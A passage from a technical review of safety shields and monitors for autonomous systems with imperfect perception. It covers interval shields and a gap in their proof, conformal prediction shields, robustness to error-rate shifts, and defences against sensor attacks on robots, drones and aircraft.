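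and raises an alarm if the risk exceeds a threshold. Suppose the last reading leaves two possible states, one harmless and one already in violation, and the probability of the second lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The monitor then reports a risk of 0.3. If the true model lies within the intervals, it never reports less risk than a monitor that knows the true model exactly.

To find the highest risk, Skurka and colleagues copy the model once for each reading in the sequence and link the copies in order. They then convert the linked copies into an MDP in which each "action" is a choice of transition probabilities, and find the choices that make a violation most likely given the readings. The computation takes polynomial time. Because each step has its own copy, the choice can differ from step to step, as emission probabilities can in the Envelope shield.

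A shield could use the same idea to find an action's exact lowest score under a changing table, by putting the updates for the whole history into one linear program instead of summarising them in a box. But the program would grow with every step, whereas the work per envelope update stays about the same.

Skurka and colleagues compared their monitor with two that learn from data without a model, one based on regression and one on a neural network with conformal prediction. The table gives the results for an airport model with 1,170 states. The rates are averages over all alarm thresholds from 0 to 1. Even the ideal monitor, which has access to the true probabilities, misses most dangers by this measure because it almost never raises an alarm at high thresholds.

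| Monitor | Dangers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 72.5% | 16.4% |
| Interval hidden Markov model | 71.3% | 17.4% |
| Regression | 74.8% | 16.5% |
| Conformal prediction | 38.3% | 50.3% |

The interval monitor stayed closest to the ideal one while missing slightly fewer dangers. The conformal monitor missed far fewer but gave about three times as many false alarms. Skurka and colleagues attribute this to its assumption that the system behaves deterministically.

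They also tested a monitor with single estimates instead of intervals. In a model of two robots that must avoid each other, this monitor underestimated the risk for almost half of the sequences of readings, though usually only slightly. The interval monitor almost always overestimated it. Averaged over the thresholds, intervals cut the share of missed dangers from 76.1% to 70.6% but raised the share of false alarms from 17.1% to 21.4%. The difference was greater in a model with situations that rarely appeared in the training data. There, the single estimates sometimes gave a low risk for a very dangerous sequence, while the wide intervals gave a high one.

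The monitor's caution depends on its intervals containing the true probabilities. Skurka and colleagues' learning method guarantees only that the intervals converge to the true values as the data grow without limit. Clopper–Pearson intervals have a stronger guarantee, because they contain the true value with a stated confidence for any number of images. The learning method must also be given the states and the possible transitions. When Skurka and colleagues withheld some state variables in a simple board game, the interval monitor underestimated some risks, though fewer than the monitor that used single estimates. On their largest models, every learned monitor gave estimates far from the ideal.

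In a collision model with 2,161 states, one estimate took 20 milliseconds with intervals and 1.8 milliseconds with single values. That is fast enough for many vehicles, but an alarm prevents an accident only if a safe response is still available when it sounds.

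## What does the interval shield guarantee over a whole run, and when does the guarantee lapse?

The Envelope shield checks one action at a time. Scarbro and Mangal proved two theorems about it, one for a single action and one for a run of H steps. Both depend on the intervals containing the true error rates.

### From one action to H steps

Suppose the true emission probabilities lie within their intervals. The first theorem states that, whatever the agent has done and read so far, every action a that the shield allows satisfies

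P(Ω allows a in the true state | history) ≥ β

Each update keeps every belief that the intervals permit, so the envelope always contains the belief based on the true rates. The action's score under that belief can't be below the lowest score in the envelope, which is at least β.

This holds for any table Ω. The second theorem needs a table built from a safe set C, in which every action that Ω allows inside C keeps the system in C with probability at least γ. If the run starts in C and every action comes from the shield, then

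P_data[ P_run(the agent stays in C for H steps) ≥ (βγ)^H ] ≥ λ

P_run is the probability over chance events during a run, such as slips and misreadings. P_data is the probability over the random selection of the test images that engineers used to compute the intervals.

For example, let λ = 0.95, β = 0.95, γ = 1 and H = 20, which makes (βγ)^H about 0.358. If 100 teams each collected their own test images and built a shield, about 95 or more of the shields should keep the agent in C in at least 35.8% of runs. The theorem gives no guarantee for the others. Repeating the run doesn't help a team with faulty intervals, because every run uses the same intervals, as would every aircraft in a fleet that shared one table.

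### A gap in the proof

Scarbro and Mangal's proof of the second theorem has four steps.

1. With probability at least λ, the intervals contain all the true rates. Assume that they do.
2. Suppose the agent has stayed in C so far. By the first theorem, Ω allows the chosen action in the true state with probability at least β.
3. If Ω allows the action, the next state is in C with probability at least γ.
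4. Each step therefore preserves at least a fraction βγ of the remaining probability of safety, which leaves at least (βγ)^H after H steps.

The second step needs more than the first theorem provides. The theorem gives a probability based on the history of actions and readings, but the proof applies it to runs that have never left C. The history doesn't determine which runs those are, and the probability can be lower among them.

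A small example breaks the bound. Let β = 0.9 and γ = 1, and suppose the readings carry no information. The first action has a score of 0.9 and takes the agent out of C in the other 10% of runs. The shield then considers a second action:

| Where the agent is | Probability | Does Ω allow the second action? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| In C, at a first position | 0.80 | Yes | Stays in C |
| In C, at a second position | 0.10 | No | Leaves C |
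| Outside C | 0.10 | Yes | Returns to C |

The second action also scores 0.9, so the shield allows it. But the agent stays in C throughout in only 80% of runs, below the guaranteed 0.9² = 81%.

If Ω allows no action outside C, and an agent that leaves C can never return, then every state in which Ω allows the action belongs to a run that has never left C. Discarding the runs that have left C therefore removes only cases in which Ω forbids the action, so the probability that Ω allows the action cannot fall.

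Scarbro and Mangal's definition of Ω does not ensure the first condition, because it also allows actions in states outside C if they lead back into C with probability at least γ. In TaxiNet, both conditions hold if C contains every state except the failure state, which the model can never leave. For other systems, a designer could add a marker to the state that records whether the agent has ever left C, and let Ω allow no actions once the marker is set. This doubles the number of states.

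A weaker bound survives without either condition. If γ = 1, the agent can leave C only after an action that Ω forbids in the true state. That happens with probability at most 1 − β at each step, so by the union bound the agent stays in C for H steps with probability at least

1 − H(1 − β)

With β = 0.95 and 20 steps, this bound is zero. With β = 0.9974 it is 94.8%, almost the same as the original bound of 94.9%. The gap between the two bounds therefore matters little at thresholds high enough to give a strong guarantee.

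The theorem also assumes that the shield allows at least one action at every step. When it allows none, the guarantee depends on the fallback. If the agent can stop and remain in C, the bound still holds, but the agent does not finish its task.

### How quickly the bound shrinks

The next table gives the bound for γ = 1.

| β | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 12.2% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 35.8% | 0.6% |
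| 0.99 | 81.8% | 36.6% |
| 0.999 | 98.0% | 90.5% |

A 95% guarantee over 20 steps requires a β of about 0.9974, but the highest threshold in Scarbro and Mangal's tests was 0.95. Imperfect dynamics reduce the bound further. With β = 0.95 and γ = 0.9, the bound over 20 steps is 4.4%.

Raising β makes the shield more likely to block every action. With β = 0.9974, the shield would block every action of the three-position robot after one reading of l from a uniform belief, even if the estimated error rates were exactly right. A second reading of l would raise the score of "steer right" to 0.9999, but with intervals from 100 images per position, its lowest score would be 0.99, still below β.

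Scarbro and Mangal compared the bound with simulated runs on TaxiNet and on Obstacle, a grid task with 50 states and only three readings. In both models γ is 1. They ran each setting 200 times, for 20 steps on TaxiNet and 25 on Obstacle. Under "random" error rates, each run used a table of rates drawn from within the intervals. Under "adversarial" rates, an optimiser searched the intervals for one fixed table that caused many failures. The last two columns give the share of runs that ended without a failure and, in brackets, the share that got stuck.

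| Task | β | Guaranteed | Random rates | Adversarial rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 0.85 | 3.9% | 56.5% (12.0%) | 65.0% (9.5%) |
| TaxiNet | 0.90 | 12.2% | 74.5% (21.5%) | 66.5% (20.0%) |
| TaxiNet | 0.95 | 35.8% | 66.0% (26.5%) | 73.0% (34.5%) |
| Obstacle | 0.85 | 1.7% | 88% (65%) | 82% (60%) |
| Obstacle | 0.90 | 7.2% | 88% (71%) | 90% (71%) |
| Obstacle | 0.95 | 27.7% | 94% (81%) | 92% (79%) |

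All the observed rates are well above the bound, partly because stuck runs count as avoiding failure. On TaxiNet with β = 0.95 and random rates, 66% of runs avoided failure, but only 39.5% completed all 20 steps. On Obstacle, about 14% of runs completed all 20 steps.

The adversarial rates were not a true worst case. The optimiser scored each candidate table on only five runs, and in three of the six rows the shield failed less often under adversarial rates than under random ones. With 200 runs per setting, each TaxiNet percentage has a standard error of about three points, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

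### When error rates leave their intervals

If deployment shift moves an emission probability outside its interval, the first theorem no longer applies, but the shield keeps calculating scores as before.

Suppose low sun makes the three-position robot's network misread the right edge as l in 30% of images, far above the upper bound of 7.8%. After one reading of l from a uniform belief, the shield still calculates a lowest score of 0.91 for "steer right" and allows it at β = 0.90. With the new error rate, the action's true score is

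(0.90 + 0.05) ÷ (0.90 + 0.05 + 0.30) = 0.76

Engineers could widen the interval to include 30%. The lowest score would then be 0.73, and the shield would correctly block the action, but it would also block it in good light. Two readings of l in a row would raise the lowest score only to about 0.87. The robot would need a third reading, which would raise the score to about 0.95, before the shield let it steer right.

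Wider intervals therefore suit changes that engineers can anticipate and are willing to guard against all the time. For other changes, they can check the old intervals with the test from Peper and colleagues, but that requires knowing the true states in the new environment.

### How much change a controller can tolerate

Engineers can also use the robustness analysis that Kraske and colleagues published in April 2026. Given a limit on how much expected reward a controller may lose, it finds the largest δ such that the loss stays within that limit as long as no emission probability changes by more than δ.

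The controller must have a finite list of memory states. Each memory state specifies an action, and the next reading determines which memory state follows. Combining the memory states with the states of the environment gives a Markov chain, a model that moves between states at random without further choices. For a given δ, the algorithm finds the emission probabilities within the tolerance that minimize the expected reward. Increasing δ can never raise this minimum, so the algorithm can find the limit by repeatedly halving the range that contains it.

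Kraske and colleagues tested this on three standard problems. In Tiger, an agent listens at two doors to find out which one hides a tiger. In Baby, the agent decides whether to feed a baby based on its crying. In RockSample, a rover on a 5 × 5 grid uses a noisy sensor to look for valuable rocks. The table gives δ for the case where error rates may change during the run.

| Acceptable loss of reward | Tiger | Baby | RockSample |
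|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.003 | 0.027 | 0.141 |
| 25% | 0.015 | 0.141 | 0.706 |
| 45% | 0.026 | 0.262 | 1 |

For a 5% loss, the RockSample controller tolerated a change about 45 times as large as the Tiger controller did. A δ of 1 means no permitted change can cause more than the acceptable loss. The worst possible loss on this RockSample task was about 35%, because the rover can earn part of its reward without relying on the sensor.

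These tolerances also indicate how much test data a controller needs. In the usual version of Tiger, listening is 85% accurate. Measuring that rate to within 0.003 with 95% confidence takes roughly 50,000 trials, while measuring it to within 0.14 takes a few dozen.

The method can help a designer choose between controllers that perform equally well under their design assumptions. Kraske and colleagues compared two rules for inspecting manufactured parts, one designed for a machine with 99% accuracy and one for a machine with about 90%. Each accepted about one faulty part in a hundred on the machine it was designed for. The rule for the less accurate machine tolerated much larger errors before it accepted too many faulty parts.

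The largest problem, with 16,385 environment states, took 31 minutes when rates could change during the run. A RockSample task with 6,273 states took nearly six minutes with changing rates and about three and a half hours with fixed ones, and a small version of Tiger ran out of memory. In a simplified rover problem, the extra computation raised the tolerance for a 10% loss only slightly, from 0.101 with changing rates to 0.108 with fixed ones.

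If the reward is 1 for a safe run and 0 otherwise, the same calculation gives a tolerance for the probability of safety. But it would be hard to apply to the Envelope shield, because the shield's limits on the belief can take a huge number of values, and each combination would need its own memory state.

### Errors that last

Lasting glare also breaks the guarantee, even if the overall error rates are correct, because it makes a repeated misreading far more likely than the intervals permit. With β = 0.95, a second reading of l is enough for the shield to allow "steer right". But if that reading repeats the first because of the glare, it adds no information, and the score could still be as low as 0.91 under the intervals, which is below the threshold.

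One remedy is to include the cause of the errors in the state. Splitting each position into "glare" and "no glare" lets the model use different error rates for each and represent how long glare usually lasts. This doubles the number of states. Engineers also need test images from both conditions and the probabilities of glare starting and ending.

### Wrong dynamics and coarse states

An error in the transition probabilities can make γ too high. If a model gives γ = 1 but the real system has a 1% chance of leaving C after an allowed action, the bound for β = 0.95 over 20 steps falls from 35.8% to 29.3%.

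The other effect is harder to correct because the belief update also relies on the transition probabilities. If a robot's wheels slip more often than the model assumes, the robot may still be at the edge when the shield assigns most of the probability to the centre. The action scores are then wrong even if the perception intervals are right.

Dividing a continuous system into a finite set of states can cause both kinds of error. Scarbro and Mangal's CartPole task, in which a cart balances a pole, divides the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation speed into three ranges each, which gives 82 states including a failure state. Each angle range covers about 10 degrees, and the pole behaves differently at one end of a range than at the other. The value γ = 1 applies to the 82-state model, not to the physical pole.

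Mathematicians have methods for bounding the difference between a continuous random system and its finite model. Scarbro and Mangal suggest either using such a bound when constructing C or subtracting the error from γ, but leave the details to future work. Lowering γ would not by itself correct the belief update.

### Deliberate attacks

An attacker can cause errors at the most harmful moment. The Envelope shield's guarantee covers such errors only while every error rate stays within its interval, and an attacker who controls a sensor may push the rates outside intervals estimated from ordinary test images.

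Suppose an attacker makes the three-position robot read l whenever it is at the right edge. If the robot starts with a uniform belief and reads l twice, the shield again allows "steer right" at β = 0.95. Under this attack, the action's true score is only 0.45.

Control engineers have studied such attacks on safety filters, which resemble shields but usually adjust continuous commands such as a steering angle. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, protect a filter against an attacker who can change each pixel of an image by a limited amount. The filter works as follows:

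1. A verification program bounds the network's output over every image that the attacker could have started from.
2. The filter widens these bounds by the network's maximum ordinary error. This gives a box that contains the true state.
3. If the proposed command is safe for every state in the box, the filter passes it on. Otherwise it picks the command with the best worst-case outcome.

In a simulated taxiing test, an attack that changed pixel values by at most 0.021 drove an unprotected aircraft off the runway, but an aircraft with the filter stayed on. The box of possible positions briefly extended past the runway's edge, so the filter could not rule out that the aircraft had already left the runway. It applied the sharpest right turn available, which moved every position in the box in a safe direction. Each step took about 0.03 seconds.

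The guarantee requires a known limit on the attack's strength and a hard limit on the network's ordinary error. All at-risk states in the box must also share the same safe direction, and the system has to check this while it runs. If the aircraft might be at either edge, the guarantee fails because a turn that is safe at one edge is dangerous at the other. The interval shield can get stuck in the same situation.

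Attack detectors have a limitation of their own. Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026), in *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, studied linear systems with a detector that raises an alarm when a measurement differs too much from its predicted value. A careful attacker can keep each difference just below the alarm threshold and still push the state estimate steadily away from the truth. The error under such an attack is at most

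G_d × D + G_a × ν

where D is the limit on ordinary disturbances, ν is the alarm threshold, and the two G factors measure how strongly disturbances and false measurements affect the estimate. If this exceeds the error bound that the safety filter assumes, an attacker may be able to make the filter ineffective without triggering an alarm.

Engineers can check this before deployment, without knowing the attacker's strategy. But Stafström and colleagues proved that if the threshold is high enough to rule out false alarms, the error bound under attack is at least as large as the ordinary one, and almost always larger. Engineers can design the filter for the larger bound, which makes it more cautious, or lower the threshold, which causes false alarms. They can also give measurements less weight in the estimate, which can make the estimate less accurate in normal use. None of these is enough for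 a system that is unstable without control, because the attacker can make the error grow without limit. Such a system first needs a local controller to stabilise it.

Other safeguards act on the controller alone. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) tests three safeguards for cars that use laser distance sensors: the car brakes hard only if an obstacle appears in several consecutive detections, it changes its braking gradually, and it slows down when its perception becomes unstable. These rules are easy to add to an existing car, but the first delays braking for a real obstacle and does not stop an attack that lasts long enough.

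### Comparing several sensors

An attacker who controls one sensor may not control the others. In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) assume that up to s of a drone's p sensors may be under attack, without knowing which. For every group of p − s sensors, their filter checks whether the recent measurements fit a single path of the drone, given the commands it received and a limit on ordinary noise. Each group that passes gives a small region of possible states. The filter then finds the commands that are safe for all these regions and picks the one closest to the proposed command.

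If two position sensors disagree and either could be under attack, the filter may have to treat both positions as possible. The drone in the tests had two sensors for each of two position coordinates and two velocities, so the number of sensors, p, was 8. There are 8 groups to check if one sensor may be under attack, and 28 if two may be. The method also requires that whichever s sensors fail, the drone's state can be worked out from the rest. In simulations and flights with a real drone, the filter kept the drone safe during attacks.

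The safety theorem assumes that a suitable command always exists. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to verify and that, under some attacks, no command removes the danger. In that case, their drone uses a zero-velocity command, which the theorem does not cover.

A simpler check compares measurements from two kinds of sensor. *Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems with Multiple Sensor Modalities* (Balakrishnan, Bernard and colleagues, 2024) simulates a factory where cameras and radio tags both track workers near robot arms. The system accepts a worker's position if the two measurements have stayed within 5 centimetres of each other for half a second. Otherwise, it assumes the worker could have walked in any direction at top speed since the last accepted position. A robot stops if the worker could have entered the area around it.

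Balakrishnan and colleagues used conformal prediction on 1,000 simulated one-minute runs to test the 5-centimetre limit. They concluded that accepted positions in a new run would be within 80 centimetres of the true ones with 95% probability. The result applies to runs like the simulated ones, in which the radio errors were random noise. An attacker who shifted both measurements by the same amount would pass the check.

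## How does conformal prediction make a shield cautious about misreadings?

The interval shield needs exact transition probabilities, bounds on every emission probability, and a belief update after each reading. A conformal shield works from a single image. It turns the probabilities that the network assigns to the states into a prediction set, which is a list of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. It then allows only actions that are safe in every state on the list.

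### From probabilities to a set

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer presented the theory of conformal prediction in a 2005 book. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, uses labelled calibration images that played no part in training the network. It has four steps:

1. Run the network on n calibration images.
2. Give each image a score of 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the true state. A confident correct answer scores close to 0 and a confident misreading close to 1.
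3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the cut-off, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.
4. For a new image, work out the score that each state would have if it were the true one. The prediction set consists of every state whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

With 300 calibration images and α = 0.05, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 301 × 0.95 = 285.95, so the cut-off is the 286th smallest score.

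Suppose engineers collect 300 images of the three-position robot at random positions, and the network misreads 30 of them. Its single estimates are then right 90% of the time. At most 14 of the 300 images can score above the cut-off, so the prediction sets must include the true state for at least 16 of the 30 misread images. To include it, the sets also list states to which the network assigned lower probabilities.

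The same rule works for things other than positions. For example, *SafePath* (2025) applies it to candidate paths for a car whose planner is a language model.

### Why the true state is usually in the set

The coverage guarantee rests on exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration images and the new image could have come in any order with equal probability. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, derive the guarantee from the rank of the new score:

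1. Add the new image's score, calculated for its true state, to the 300 calibration scores.
2. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 301.
3. If its rank is 286 or lower, it is no higher than the cut-off, so the true state is in the prediction set.
4. The probability of this is 286/301, or 95.02%.

In general, the probability is at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because k is rounded up. Ties between scores can only raise the probability.

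The argument doesn't require the network's probabilities to be accurate. An overconfident network gives high scores to its misread images, which raises the cut-off and makes the sets larger. A bad network therefore produces sets that are valid but too large to be useful.

A very small α requires more calibration images. At α = 0.005, k would be larger than n with fewer than 199 images, and only the set of all states would have guaranteed coverage.

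The 95% is also an average over possible calibration samples. If the images are independent, nearly half of all samples of 300 give a cut-off with true coverage below 95%, and about one in fifteen gives coverage below 93%. The interval shield's guarantee uses λ for chance in the test data and a separate probability for chance in the run.

### The shield

Scarbro and colleagues combine the prediction set with the perfect-perception table Ω:

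allow a if Ω allows a in every state of the prediction set

Suppose the three-position robot's cut-off is 0.93, so a state needs a probability of at least 0.07 to be in the set. The network's best estimate is the left edge for all three of these images:

| Image | Probability of L | Probability of C | Probability of R | Prediction set | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | {L} | steer right |
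| Blurred | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.03 | {L, C} | steer right |
| Glare | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 | {L, C, R} | none |

Adding C to the set still leaves "steer right" allowed, because that action is safe at the centre too. Adding R leaves the robot with no allowed action, because no action is safe at both edges. A shield that used only the single estimate would allow "steer right" in all three cases. If the robot were actually at the right edge when it took the glare image, that shield would let it steer off the taxiway, while the conformal shield would stop it. With the other two images, the conformal shield would also let it steer off, because their sets omit R.

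When the set contains the true state, Ω also allows every action that the shield allows. So for a new image exchangeable with the calibration images, the chance that the shield allows an action that Ω forbids is at most α. The chance can be lower, because the shield sometimes allows only safe actions even when the set omits the true state. For example, if the robot is at the centre and the set is {L}, the shield allows only "steer right", which is safe.

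The chance that the shield permits a forbidden action can be higher among the images for which it allows any action. Suppose the shield allows no action for 60% of images, and the sets for 5% of images omit the true state. If that 5% falls entirely within the other 40%, the shield permits a forbidden action in up to one in eight of the cases where the robot can move.

Scarbro and colleagues aimed for a local guarantee that an allowed action carries a risk of at most r with probability at least 1 − α. They left the proof to future work because a shielded agent may not encounter the same mix of images as in the calibration data. The guarantee would still be optimistic, because the risk σ is calculated assuming perfect perception and the safest behaviour after the action.

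A very accurate network can produce an empty set of states. If the cut-off is 0.2, a state needs a probability of at least 0.8 to be included, so an image with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives an empty set. Taken literally, the rule then allows every action, because the set contains no state in which an action could be unsafe. A designer has to handle this case separately, for instance by always including the most likely state.

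### No image model and no belief

Scarbro and colleagues chose this design partly because shields for POMDPs need a model of how each state produces readings. They also object that such shields require an agent that computes beliefs, which many real systems don't do. The conformal shield replaces the table of emission probabilities with a single cut-off. At runtime it compares each state's probability with the cut-off and finds the actions common to the selected rows of Ω.

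Like the belief update of Schäfers and colleagues, it also uses the network's confidence in each image, which a table of emission probabilities discards.

However, as Scarbro and Mangal point out, the method ignores the history of readings. In the earlier example, the robot was probably at the right edge and then received the misleading reading l. The Single-Belief shield blocked "steer right", but a conformal shield with the set {L} would allow only that action.

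Like a belief support, a prediction set lists possible states without their probabilities. But it is computed from each image alone, and it may not include the true state.

With 15 states, there are 32,767 possible prediction sets, the same as the number of belief supports. Scarbro and colleagues therefore suggest computing the allowed actions during operation, only for the sets that occur.

### The simulated taxiway

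To test the shield, Scarbro and colleagues placed a simulated Turtlebot4 robot at random positions on the taxiway in the Gazebo simulator and recorded 5,500 camera images with the true position and heading. They used 60% of the images to train the network, 10% to tune it, and 15% (825 images) each for calibration and testing. The network had two outputs, one giving probabilities for the five distance classes and the other for the three heading classes.

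The training set included randomly mirrored images. Mirroring a picture taken left of the centreline makes it look like one taken on the right, so its label has to switch sides too. Otherwise the network would learn to confuse the two sides, and the prediction sets would often contain both, the combination most likely to leave the robot stuck.

The table Ω looked five steps ahead. The team combined coverage settings of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.995 with risk limits r of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and modelled three kinds of controller for each combination:

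- The worst-case controller picks the most harmful action that the shield allows.
- The random controller picks any allowed action with equal probability.
- The safest controller picks the action whose highest risk across the prediction set is lowest.

To model perception, the team counted how often the network returned each prediction set for each true state in the test images. The shield doesn't use these counts. The model checker PRISM then calculated the probabilities of failing, getting stuck and finishing for runs of 1 to 30 steps that began centred and straight. For the baseline, which used the network's single best estimate, the team modelled perception with the same kind of counts.

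### Coverage of two outputs at once

The robot's state combines distance and heading, but the coverage settings apply to each output separately. A prediction set for the state contains the true combination only if the distance set and the heading set both contain their true values. By the union bound, the joint coverage is at least 1 − 2α.

| Coverage of each output | Guaranteed joint coverage | Joint coverage if misses are independent |
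|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 90.25% |
| 99% | 98% | 98.01% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 99.0025% |

If each of the two outputs covers the truth exactly 95% of the time, both cover it 95% of the time only when they always miss on the same images. If they always miss on different images, that falls to 90%, so the 0.95 setting guarantees that the true state is in the set for at least nine images in ten. A single wrong output can cause a failure, as the misread headings did in the original TaxiNet model.

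To guarantee 95% coverage for both outputs jointly, engineers can set α to 0.025 for each. With 825 calibration images, this moves each cut-off from the 785th smallest score to the 806th. Engineers can also split the permitted 5% miss rate unevenly, giving the larger share to the output that is harder to predict.

Engineers can also calibrate distance and heading as one output. If the score for an image is the larger of its distance and heading scores, a single cut-off gives joint coverage of at least 95% without a union bound. Alternatively, they could multiply the two probabilities and score each combination by 1 minus the product. Suppose the network gives "left" 0.7, "far left" 0.3, "straight" 0.8 and "pointing left" 0.2. If the separate sets include all four labels, they allow four combinations, including "far left, pointing left", whose product is only 0.06. A cut-off of 0.9 on the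 product score would exclude that combination, because its score is 0.94. The coverage guarantee holds even if the distance and heading errors are not independent, because it depends only on the ranks of the scores.

The same problem arises in street scenes, where perception has more outputs. *Conformal Prediction for Semantically-Aware Autonomous Perception in Urban Environments* (Doula, Güdelhöfer and colleagues, 2025) extends conformal prediction so that the sets for several perception tasks cover the true labels and contain labels that are consistent with each other.

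### Fewer failures, more stuck runs

On the simulated taxiway, raising the coverage setting lowered the probability of failure and raised the probability of getting stuck. Higher coverage produces larger prediction sets, and the states in a larger set are less likely to share a safe action.

At 0.95, the shielded robot rarely got stuck and was more likely than the baseline to complete its run. A stricter risk limit at this setting reduced failures further and made the robot only slightly more likely to get stuck. At 0.99 and 0.995, the robot failed less often than the baseline but completed fewer runs, because it was very likely to get stuck. A stricter risk limit at these settings made it even more likely to get stuck.

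Failures drop at high coverage partly because more runs get stuck. The model ends a run as soon as the menu is empty, so a robot that gets stuck at step five can't fail at step twenty. Whether the robot would really be safe depends on the fallback, which Scarbro and colleagues left out of the model. Scarbro and Mangal later found a similar pattern when they compared the conformal shield directly with interval shields.

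Scarbro and colleagues report that the baseline could never get stuck, because its table allowed at least one action in each state. This seems inconsistent with their published motion model when r is 0.1. At the far left, pointing left, even the best command carries a risk of 0.145 over two moves, and looking five steps ahead can't lower that risk.

The calculated probabilities are exact for the model, but the model is built from limited data. If the 825 test images were spread evenly, each state had about 55, while the two outputs can form 217 different non-empty sets. The frequencies of rare sets are therefore rough estimates, and the calculation puts no intervals around them. It also draws a new prediction set independently at every step, so it doesn't represent glare that spoils several images in a row.

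Model checking took less than 0.01 seconds on average for one step and between 0.2 and 1.5 seconds for 30 steps. It slowed as the coverage setting rose from 0.95 to 0.99, then sped up at 0.995 because so many sets included most of the states that there were fewer distinct sets to analyse.

### Conformal hazard maps

Some agents need a map of dangerous ground more than a list of their own possible positions. *Learning to Navigate Under Imperfect Perception* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025) presents COPPOL, a method in which a network estimates the probability that each pixel of a satellite image is hazardous. COPPOL marks as hazardous every pixel whose probability reaches a threshold set by conformal calibration.

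The quantity it controls is the share of an image's hazardous pixels that the map misses. The system picks the highest threshold for which

(sum of the missed shares in N calibration images + 1) ÷ (N + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 stands for the worst case, in which the map misses every hazard in the new image. For example, if the average missed share over 99 calibration images is 4%, the left-hand side is (3.96 + 1) ÷ 100 = 4.96%, which is acceptable for α = 0.05. Under exchangeability, the expected missed share in a new image is then at most α.

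This guarantee differs from the coverage guarantee of a prediction set. An expected miss of 5% could mean that every map omits a thin rim of each crater, or that one map in twenty omits all the craters.

Bethell and colleagues tested the method on images of lunar craters and of water on Earth. They compared it with the plain network and with dropout, which averages repeated runs of the network with random parts switched off. The table gives the share of hazardous pixels that each method found and the share of the pixels it marked as hazardous that really were.

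| Method | Crater pixels found | Crater marks correct | Water pixels found | Water marks correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 10.4% | 44.6% | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| Dropout | 6.2% | 48.3% | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| Conformal | 43.0% | 26.6% | 98.7% | 86.0% |
| Conformal with dropout | 69.3% | 25.7% | 99.7% | 72.9% |

When craters are counted whole rather than by pixel, the plain network found 60% of them, the conformal version 72% and the version with dropout 80%. The basic conformal method changes only the threshold, so a designer could have produced the same maps by lowering the threshold by hand. Calibration ties the threshold to a stated miss rate. But Bethell and colleagues do not report the α they used, and a method that misses 57% of crater pixels could satisfy its guarantee only if α was roughly 0.57 or more.

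A reinforcement-learning agent then used the maps to move one pixel at a time towards a goal. Its reward is −1.05 for entering a marked pixel and +0.95 for a step towards the goal on unmarked ground. This discourages the agent from crossing marked areas but doesn't block it, so COPPOL is not a shield. COPPOL's guarantee applies to the map as a whole, not to the agent's route. An agent that has learned to avoid marked ground will meet hazards mainly where the map missed them.

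In one of the crater environments, agents with non-conformal maps spent about a third of their training time in real hazards. The conformal map reduced this to about a fifth, and the version with dropout to less than 8%. The average distance to the nearest crater rose from about 6 to 8 pixels. After about 40,000 training steps, agents with all four kinds of map reached the goal in nearly every episode, so the extra caution didn't stop them from completing the task.

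Bethell and colleagues also describe the method as robust to distribution shift. They tested this by adding random noise to the distances the agent received, such as its distance to the nearest marked hazard. The satellite images stayed the same, so the test did not challenge the calibrated threshold. Badjie, Cecílio and Friedrich (2026) studied image segmentation on street scenes, including a new dataset from Lisbon, and found that a change of dataset weakened this kind of conformal risk control. They recommend continuous monitoring and recalibration.

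### Error bounds that depend on the state

When a network estimates a number, such as a position in metres, conformal prediction can bound its error. The score is the size of the error on a calibration image, and the cut-off becomes a margin around each new estimate. A single margin for all situations has to be wide enough for the hardest ones, so it is wider than it needs to be where the network is nearly always accurate.

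Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, divide the possible states into M regions and calculate a margin for each. They calibrate on whole runs instead of separate images. A run's score for a region is its largest error in that region. Errors within a run can therefore depend on each other, as they do when glare persists, provided the runs are exchangeable.

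Each region has a permitted miss rate of α/M, so by the union bound, all the margins hold throughout a new run with probability at least 1 − α. Adding regions lowers the rate permitted for each one, so each must use a higher-ranked score as its margin. With 1,500 calibration runs and α = 0.05, a single region uses the 75th largest score, while each of seven regions uses the 10th largest. Splitting the states helps only if the errors differ enough between regions to outweigh this effect.

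The team tested the method on Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which a weak car must roll back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from an image, while the controller received the true speed. The team simulated 4,000 runs with blurred images, which the network had not seen in training, and used half of the runs for calibration.

A verification program then calculated every state the car could reach over 90 steps if the errors stayed within the margins. Smaller reachable sets make it easier to prove that the car avoids danger. The researchers compared their method with an earlier one whose margins vary with time instead of state.

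| Margins | Largest reachable set | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One for all states | 0.939 | 1,066 s |
| Varying with time | 0.225 | 1,044 s |
| Three optimised regions | 0.203 | 2,084 s |
| Seven equal regions | 0.203 | 9,745 s |
| Seven optimised regions | 0.115 | 5,249 s |

Using seven regions instead of the time-based method roughly halved the largest reachable set, but the calculation took five times as long. A reachable set that overlaps several regions splits into branches, and the program has to follow each one. The researchers chose the regions with a search algorithm that gave more weight to errors early in a run, because these have more time to grow.

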